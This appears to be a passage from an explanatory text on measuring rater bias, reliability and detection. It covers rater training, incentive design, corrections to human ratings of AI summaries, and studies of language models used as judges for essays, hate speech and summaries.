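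Before spending money, a manager should find out which kind of error is larger. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of scores from a large essay examination. They estimated that rater effects typically moved the final grade by about 2 points on a 50-point scale, and that 10% of essays would receive a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this error came from unreliability, so correcting each rater's severity would have removed only a small part of it, whereas a second independent rating would have halved the variance of the noise.

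### Matching the remedy to the problem

| What the estimates show | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good detection, with errors mostly in one direction | The rater draws the line in a different place | Recalibrate the rater or correct the scores |
| Poor detection, with errors in both directions | The rater can't tell the grades apart | Retrain, with practice and feedback |
| Most raters confuse the same two grades | The guidelines are unclear | Rewrite the rubric |
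| Clear and well-measured differences in detection | Equal votes waste information | Reweight |
| Little bias, but labels that are too noisy | Too few ratings | Add raters |
| Detection close to zero on many items, even after retraining | The rater is guessing | Remove the rater |

A project can recalibrate a biased rater's existing ratings with a statistical correction, which requires nothing from the rater. It can also show the rater benchmark examples near the disputed boundary, which helps with future ratings. A project that does both has to estimate the rater's bias again afterwards, because applying the old correction to a rater who no longer has the bias creates a new bias in the opposite direction.

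A clearer rubric can help every rater. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a test where a score of 3 originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details clearly supporting the argument. The revised rubric asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. Raters can count details more easily than they can judge thoroughness, but the project has to check that the new rubric still rewards the intended quality.

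**Reweighting** means giving better raters more weight. With ordered scores and no bias, the best weights are proportional to 1/ψ², which *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* treats as the rater's consistency. If one rater has a variability of 0.4 and another 0.8, their plain average has a spread of 0.45, which is worse than the first rater alone. Weighting them 4 to 1 reduces the spread to 0.36. For yes-or-no labels, the latent class model already does this by weighting each vote by the rater's detection. Weights estimated from a few dozen ratings can be badly wrong, so equal weights are safer in that case.

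Removing a rater is rarely urgent if a model produces the labels, because the model gives no weight to a rater with no detection. Removal mainly stops the project from paying for useless ratings. With majority votes or plain averages, a guesser also makes the labels worse, so removal is more urgent. A rater with strongly negative detection may only need the instructions explained.

According to the Center for Assessment, testing programmes use raters' results on expert-scored answers to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore their work or dismiss them. Some programmes also test raters before they start. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes one in which raters study the rubric and examples of every score, then practise with feedback. To qualify, they must score at least seven out of ten answers correctly on one of two sets, with no score in that set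 off by two or more points.

Many mediocre raters pass such a short test. A rater who gives the right score 60% of the time, like the neutral rater with d = 1.68, would qualify in about three attempts out of five. This is a reason to keep monitoring raters after they qualify, when many more scores are available.

### What rater training achieves

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of rater training:

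- *Rater error training* warns raters about common faults such as leniency or overuse of the middle scores.
- *Behavioural observation training* teaches them to record what they see before they judge it.
- *Performance dimension training* explains the qualities they are supposed to score.
- *Frame-of-reference training* has them score examples of different quality and compare their scores with an agreed standard.

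Frame-of-reference training has the best record. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and confirmed that the training makes ratings more accurate. Warning raters about typical errors is riskier, because a rater who tries hard to avoid leniency may become severe instead. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) raises the possibility that such warnings introduce new biased habits.

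In rater training, practice seems to matter more than explanation. *Rater training*, a study in the International Journal of Selection and Assessment, compared each part of frame-of-reference training with a control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them increased the gain. The training content raised agreement between raters without making them more accurate.

Results in medicine are much weaker. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, reviewed 14 controlled studies of training for doctors who assess trainees. None of the four studies of technical skills, such as stitching, found a benefit, and only four of the ten studies of other skills did. Many samples were small, so the studies could have missed moderate effects. In the strongest study, a four-day course improved agreement for eight months.

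*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies with similarly mixed results. In several, training made examiners stricter. One randomized study compared trained and untrained doctors who scored videos of 242 students. After a 90-minute session, the trained doctors gave lower marks but were no closer to the expert panel's scores. In another study, raters who had trained for three days often marked excellent performances down to average. In signal detection terms, this kind of training moves the criterion without clearly improving detection. By contrast, the intelligence analysts who learned to spot AI-generated images improved at detection with little change in criterion.

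The largest recent trial in the review involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, hearing why experts had scored them as they did, and discussing them. Training didn't improve accuracy overall, but it made scores for borderline performances more accurate and reduced the variation among examiners who had been furthest from the rest. These secondary results need confirmation, but they suggest concentrating training on raters with a known problem and on examples close to the pass mark. A study of physiotherapists in the same review found that training did not help raters who were already accurate.

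Training can produce large gains when raters start with little shared understanding of the scale, but experienced examiners who use a familiar form have less to learn. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* introduced a form for assessing how resident doctors teach. Training raters to use it improved their exact agreement with an expert by 36% and raised a measure of consistency between raters from 0.04 to 0.64.

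A model can also help trainers choose what to discuss. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* used a many-facet model to find trainees whose ratings of particular crews were inconsistent with their other ratings. The trainer could then ask those trainees about those ratings, which is more useful than telling the whole class to be consistent.

### Ranking and rewarding raters

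A ranking of raters by estimated detection can look precise even when the raters are equally good. Suppose ten raters all have a d′ of 1.68, and each labels 50 positive and 50 negative items whose true labels are known. Each estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.28. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.1 and the lowest about 1.2, and a second round of items would probably produce a different order. The uncertainty is larger when the true labels are unknown.

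A project should decide in advance how much bias or noise is unacceptable, and act only if the whole interval for a rater's estimate lies beyond that limit. Florida's Rater 16 looked far noisier than the other raters until more data arrived, and Rater 19, the most severe, had scored only 70 answers. Large teams need extra care because some raters will stand out by chance. If 40 raters are all unbiased, about two of their 95% intervals for bias will exclude zero. When an estimate is suspicious but uncertain, the project should give the rater more shared items.

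Paying raters for agreeing with their colleagues can make labels worse. Suppose one item in ten is positive and the reference is a majority vote of three raters like A. Another rater like A who reads every item matches the majority 74% of the time, but a rater who answers "no" to everything without reading matches it 82% of the time and so earns more. Measuring agreement with kappa exposes this strategy, because a rater who always gives the same answer gets a kappa of zero.

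Kappa doesn't help when the majority is wrong. In the duck photographs, many workers also labeled grebes as ducks, so if pay depended on agreement, a worker who knew the difference would lose money by answering correctly. Workers would learn to guess what others would say, and their shared errors would grow. Agreement would rise too, so the labels would appear to improve.

It is safer to base bonuses on items with known labels, if raters can't recognise those items, and to count hits and correct rejections separately so that raters aren't rewarded for always giving the common answer. Even if only 10% of these items are positive, averaging a rater's accuracy on positives and on negatives gives Rater A 80%, Rater B 73%, and the rater who always says no 50%. A manager who wants B to use a different criterion can tell B directly.

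## Correcting human ratings of AI outputs and comparing them with model judges

Developers often rank AI systems by the average score that people give each system's outputs. If one system's outputs go to harsher raters, its average falls. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tried to remove this effect from scores that OpenAI had collected for its research on summarising text.

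Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage of the article and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, of which 17 were AI models or variants of them, one was a set of human-written summaries, and one copied the first three sentences of each article. The paper reports 6,312 ratings of 639 summaries, although it also calls the 639 "articles".

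At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured their agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 7 against a 6. Kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence.

These values are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often agree by chance. For factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, differed by one point 8.9% of the time and differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time. The rubric probably explains why larger differences were more common than one-point differences. It allows at most a 5 if the summary contains anything that isn't in the article, however small, so a rater who notices a minor error gives a 5 while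 one who misses it gives a 7. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from whether raters noticed an error.

### Two models move to the top

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model in which each rater has a severity and their own six thresholds between scores. Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe.

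T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest raw average rating of the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. To train a model with human feedback, OpenAI had people choose between pairs of summaries, trained a second model to predict their choices, and then trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model predicted people would choose.

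After the correction, two models trained with human feedback, one with 6.7 billion parameters and the other with 1.3 billion, ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters who avoided the ends of the scale, including Rater 10, had scored the larger model. They think some sources had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

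### Nineteen scales instead of one

The new ranking is doubtful because it compares numbers from 19 separate fits, one for each source. The scores for one source can't distinguish harsh raters from weak summaries, as with any bias that every rater shares. Each fit therefore needs its own zero, usually the average severity of that source's raters.

Suppose two sources are equally good. Raters P and Q, whose true severities are 0 and 1, score the first. Raters P and R, who both have a true severity of 0, score the second. The fit for the first source sets the average severity to zero, so it estimates the severities of P and Q as −0.5 and 0.5 and underestimates the quality of every summary by 0.5. The first source looks half a unit worse than the second purely because of its raters, which is the error the correction was meant to remove.

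Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn against comparing the raw averages with the model's estimates because the two are on different scales. The same warning applies to the 19 sources within the corrected ranking.

Fitting each source separately also makes the raters harder to compare. Many summaries had only one rater, and the 371 with more than one average about 20 per source, which is very few for linking as many as 15 raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that raters also overlapped by scoring different summaries of the same article. But those summaries come from different sources, so a fit to a single source can't use this overlap.

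The design gives another reason for doubt. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's scores by similar amounts. Correcting for severity should therefore have changed the ranking very little. The correction could matter more if raters were harsher on some sources than on others, and their estimated severities did vary by source. But a rater who is harsh only on one model's summaries may have noticed that they are worse. Estimating a separate severity for each source treats that harshness as the rater's error and raises the model's estimated quality.

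Correcting for raters can't explain one of the changes in rank. The larger human-feedback model had already moved from third to second place when the researchers fitted the partial credit model, which has no rater parameters, to the rounded average scores for each source.

A simple check would be to take the articles for which a rater scored all 19 summaries and subtract the rater's average for each article from their scores for it. This removes the rater's severity without a statistical model. If the two human-feedback models still ranked highest, the corrected ranking would be much more convincing.

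### Why widely spaced thresholds mean centrality

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of centrality, the tendency to avoid high and low scores. In one passage, raters with this tendency have thresholds that are close together, but in the next, a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates centrality. The equation supports the second account. A threshold is the level of quality at which a rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring scores, so raising the top threshold makes a 7 rarer and lowering the bottom one makes a 1 rarer.

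The table shows two invented raters with a severity of zero and evenly spaced thresholds. The average summary is at the midpoint of their thresholds, and the excellent summary is 2 units higher.

| Gap between thresholds | Standard deviation of thresholds | Average summary gets a 3, 4 or 5 | Excellent summary gets a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 88% | 26% |

The rater with wider gaps between thresholds uses the middle of the scale more, so the second account is right. It also agrees with Jin and Eckes's model, in which a larger ω spreads the thresholds and makes the rater more central. Rater 10 had very large standard deviations for many sources, so identifying this rater as central was correct.

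Centrality and severity are hard to separate in these data. When most summaries get a 7, a rater who is reluctant to give a 7 looks both central and severe. The three severe raters, 4, 10 and 12, are also the ones the paper lists as exceptions to the general pattern of scores mostly near the top of the scale.

### A single model for graders and AI systems

A better approach is to fit one model to all the scores, with a term for each grader and a term for each AI system. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose this for evaluations in which language models do some or all of the grading. For ordered scores, their model is

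$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{score}\le k)=c_k-\phi,\qquad \phi=\text{average}+\text{grader effect}+\text{system effect}$$

All the graders share the same cut-offs c_k, so a lenient grader raises φ for every output. One fit estimates all the grader and system effects, so graders can be compared with one another, and so can systems. The analyst can add a term for each pairing of grader and system, which shows whether a language model favours answers from its own family. A term for length shows whether the model prefers long answers. Another version puts human and automated graders in two groups with their own averages, so the estimate for a grader with few scores also draws on the scores of the rest of its group.

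In one of the paper's examples, a fictional researcher finds that human and automated graders appear to disagree badly. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure used earlier for the Italian comments, is below zero. Removing each grader's average effect from the predicted scores raises alpha substantially, because the disagreement came mostly from some graders scoring higher overall than others, which a correction can fix. If alpha had not changed, the likely cause would have been noise.

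All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a known bias but not how common such biases are in real graders. The model resembles the latent class signal detection model without its detection parameter. It assumes that every grader follows the same cut-offs with the same amount of noise, so it can't distinguish a careless grader from a careful one with the same average score.

### A judge that always gives the same answer

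Researchers call a language model that scores outputs a *judge*. They can have it score the same text many times, which is seldom practical with people, and check whether the scores agree. Consistent scores can still be wrong. A judge that calls every text over 200 words good would give a text the same score every time, but its detection would be zero if length had nothing to do with quality.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much repeated scoring helps. Twelve models from four companies each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times. The table breaks down the variance of the scores by source.

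| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
| Differences in judges' average severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated scores of one essay by one judge | 7.8% |
| Judges' reactions to particular topics | 1.0% |

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the 7.8% that comes from variation between them, not the 32% that comes from the judges' severity and their reactions to particular topics and essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, scored essays an average of 189 points below the human scores. Assuming the study's average noise of about 43 points per call, averaging three calls would reduce its typical error from bias and noise from 194 points to 191.

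Much of the variation between calls came from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, one judge gave exactly the same scores every time. But each judge's severity differed by no more than nine points between zero and the standard temperature.

Repeated scores also cause problems in the Rasch model, which assumes some randomness in every rater. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, near-deterministic raters vary less than the model predicts, so their infit falls well below 1. An analyst who reads low infit as centrality could therefore mistake repetition for a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The tutorial recommends using the Rasch model to diagnose individual raters, and *generalizability theory*, the kind of variance breakdown in the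 table above, to decide how many prompts, models and runs to use.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes testing a judge in two ways. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and should change after a small edit that alters that quality. The paper argues that these two properties are independent, so making a judge agree more with itself or with others should not be expected to make it notice more errors.

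### Essay scoring: models were much harsher than people

Sunkavalli put the 12 judges on one scale using a many-facet Rasch model, with the human score as zero, then checked the results against plain averages. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. The judges' scores correlated about equally with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation ignores average severity, so a team choosing a judge by correlation would have missed the largest difference among the judges.

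Setting the zero at the judges' average does not change their order or the 219-point spread. But compared with the human scores, 11 of the 12 judges were harsh, and the judges' average was about 88 points too low. Without the human scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have looked lenient, although it scored 56 points below the human average.

The Portuguese human scores come from online essay-correction platforms that didn't record who gave them, so nobody can estimate those raters' errors. The English part of the study allows a better comparison because two trained raters scored each of its 1,400 essays. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale or less. All 11 model judges tested on these essays were harsher than the trained raters in all four essay sets, by averages of 12% to 31% of the scale.

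Calibration can remove the average difference between a model judge's scores and human scores. In one test, Sunkavalli used 100 Portuguese essays with human scores to estimate each judge's offset, then corrected the judge's scores on other essays.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, average of all judges | 191 points | 160 points |
| Wrongly failed at a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite | 56% | 10% |
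| Wrongly passed at a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite | 1% | 16% |

Correcting with ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error to 167 points, but even with 100, the correction removed only about 30% of the squared error. The model judges and human raters still disagreed about which essays were good. Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, misclassified 26% of the essays.

A single offset can also be wrong for the best and worst essays. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Sorting essays by error-prone scores exaggerates this pattern, as it does for centrality, so Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale in two of the four sets, but not in the third, and the effect was reversed in the fourth.

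The offsets can change whenever a company updates its model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that switched versions between two years would see a large change in its results even if its students had not changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

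### Hate speech: models flagged comments more readily

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared models with people on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide, and a Rasch model turned their answers into a hate speech score.

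The researchers first fitted the model to human answers alone. They then kept the resulting comment scores and question difficulties fixed while estimating the severity of nine language models. The language models rated 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. A severe rater here, like a rater with a high criterion, needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily.

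They also fitted the same statistical model to the nine AI models' answers alone, using 5,990 comments. The order of the comments was similar on the two scales, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But a fit with only AI models measures each one's severity relative to the others, so the human scale was needed to show that they all lean the same way.

The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were also much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on both.

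As with the Turkish teachers, a single severity estimate hides differences between questions. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were more likely to answer yes than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally stricter on the three most extreme questions. The researchers suggest that the models interpreted the extreme questions literally and applied the general label broadly. A project that asks only for a hate speech label would therefore flag more comments than one that builds a score from all ten questions.

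Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by 46%. A model's criterion can thus shift even when the comment and the questions stay the same. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments targeting gay people less readily.

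### Summary ratings: no shared scale for people and models

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online workers had rated from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. They had 17 small, downloadable language models rate the same summaries, then fitted one many-facet model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings.

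The fits set the average severity of each group to zero, so they can't show whether the model judges were harsher than the human raters. The researchers also fitted a joint model but report no severity gap from it. They compared the groups by correlation, which doesn't depend on where zero is set.

| Comparison | Correlation of estimated quality (rank) |
|---|---|
| All 8 people with all 17 models | 0.37 |
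| All 8 people with the 7 larger models | 0.41 |
| The 3 experts with the 7 larger models | 0.69 |

Leaving out the online workers raised the correlation far more than leaving out the smallest models did. Much of the apparent disagreement between people and models may therefore have come from the human panel, so the low correlation for all eight people is not good evidence that the models were poor judges.

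For each summary and dimension, the researchers then calculated the *residual hardness*, the average gap between the actual ratings and those the Rasch model predicted. Residual hardness for people and for model judges correlated at only 0.15. The model judges' ratings were much harder to predict on whether a summary matched the article's facts, while people's ratings were harder to predict on whether it read coherently. A project could send the factual checks to people, but the researchers did only modestly better than chance at predicting which individual summaries would be easy for people and hard for model judges.

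A large residual hardness can mean that raters misread the summary, that they put different weight on the same flaw, or that the Rasch model is wrong. Residual hardness doesn't show which raters detect factual errors well.

### A signal detection model for AI raters

The studies of essays, hate speech, news summaries and OpenAI's summaries all use the many-facet Rasch model, which has no detection parameter. *"Crash Test Dummies" for AI-Enabled Clinical Assessment* (Gin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses HRM-SDT, which gives each AI rater a detection parameter as well as criteria.

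To test a system for training medical students before any student used it, researchers had language models play 40 students with different strengths. Each simulated student interviewed four virtual patients, with problems ranging from back pain to meningitis, and four AI raters scored each of the 160 conversations from 1 to 5. For each of six areas, including medical knowledge and communication, the measurement model estimated each student's ability and each case's difficulty. It also estimated each rater's detection and criteria. When a conversation gave a student no chance to show a skill, the model didn't treat the missing score as a poor one.

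The estimated abilities correlated significantly with the abilities the researchers had assigned to the virtual students in all six areas. This is useful outside evidence because the assigned abilities didn't come from the raters, but it is imperfect because a language model told to act like a weak student may not do so.

The estimates of detection and criteria were also similar for all four raters, which were the same language model with the same instructions and different random seeds. This similarity shows that the seed made little difference. But the raters are likely to make the same mistakes, which would make all four look better at detection than they are, as happened with Raters A and C. Four raters built on different language models would test detection better, and having doctors score some transcripts would show whether the consensus was right.

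### Measuring detection directly

When the true labels are known, a rater's error rates can be measured directly, without a latent class model. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist and a true label for every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained and returned 180 usable sets of verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

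Under the formulas for known labels, these rates give a d′ of about 4.3 and a criterion of about −0.9. The judge distinguished present points from missing ones very well but said yes too readily. If its impressions followed the two standard bell curves, a neutral criterion would lower its error rate from 4.7% to about 1.5%. The d′ estimate is rough because the judge wrongly rejected only about one point. Five checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would be a sensible first step.

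Zhu also shows why common reliability statistics can't replace known labels. One, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

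Temperature is a poor tool for the fourth check described earlier, in which only the criterion should move. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the effect of temperature on three small language models that answered factual questions. The signal was a correct answer, and the strength of evidence was the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. Raising the temperature moved the criterion as expected, but it also improved the separation between right and wrong answers, even though the models answered fewer questions correctly. A model may also write a different answer at a higher temperature, which changes the item.

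The evidence for correct answers also varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. In every condition, the spread for wrong answers was between about 0.5 and 0.9 times the spread for correct answers. The rater whose d′ appeared to change with each instruction had a ratio of 0.67, which is within this range.

Two other papers apply signal detection to decisions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines a hit as a model acting when it should, and a false alarm as a model acting when it shouldn't. The researchers vary the strength of the evidence and record how often the model says yes. A steep rise in the yes-rate as the evidence gets stronger means good detection, and the point where the model switches from mostly no to mostly yes gives the criterion.

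*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is about language models that check recommendations and reject faulty ones. A long, careful-looking account of how a recommendation was reached could make errors harder for the checker to detect. It could also give the checker more steps to doubt, which would lower its criterion and lead it to reject more correct work. Better checkers would help with the first problem, and a clearer threshold for rejection would help with the second.

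### What a detection parameter would add

| Study | Raters | Method | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | 15 people | Many-facet Rasch model, one fit per source | Not estimated |
| Sunkavalli | 12 language models | Many-facet Rasch model and variance components | Not estimated |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | 9 language models on a human scale | Many-facet Rasch model | Not estimated |
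| Cong and colleagues | 8 people and 17 language models | Many-facet Rasch model, one fit per group | Not estimated |
| Dubois and colleagues | Simulated people and language models | Ordered logistic regression | Not estimated |
| Gin and colleagues | 4 copies of one language model | HRM-SDT | Estimated for each rater |
| Zhu | 1 language model | Comparison with known labels | Can be calculated |
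| Cacioli | 3 language models | Signal detection model with unequal spreads | Estimated for each model |

The basic Rasch model gives a noisy judge the same weight as a precise one. If one neutral judge has d = 1.68 and another has d = 3.36, the first gives the right score 60% of the time in the middle of the scale and the second 91% of the time. The second judge should count about two and a half times as much in a weighted average.

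A detection parameter would also be useful for the essay judges. Correcting for their severity left about 70% of the squared error, and Sunkavalli's Rasch model does not separate the remaining error due to poor detection from that due to judges confusing particular grades. The judges correlate similarly with the human scores, which suggests that their detection may not differ much and that weighting them would then bring only a small gain.

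Fitting a latent class model to ratings from people and language models together can bias the comparison between them. If 12 language models all favor long essays and two people don't, the two people will appear, like Rater D, to have poor detection. An analyst who wants to compare the models with people should estimate the classes from human ratings or known labels and hold them fixed, much as Sachdeva and Boudol did with their hate speech scale, before estimating each model's detection and criteria.
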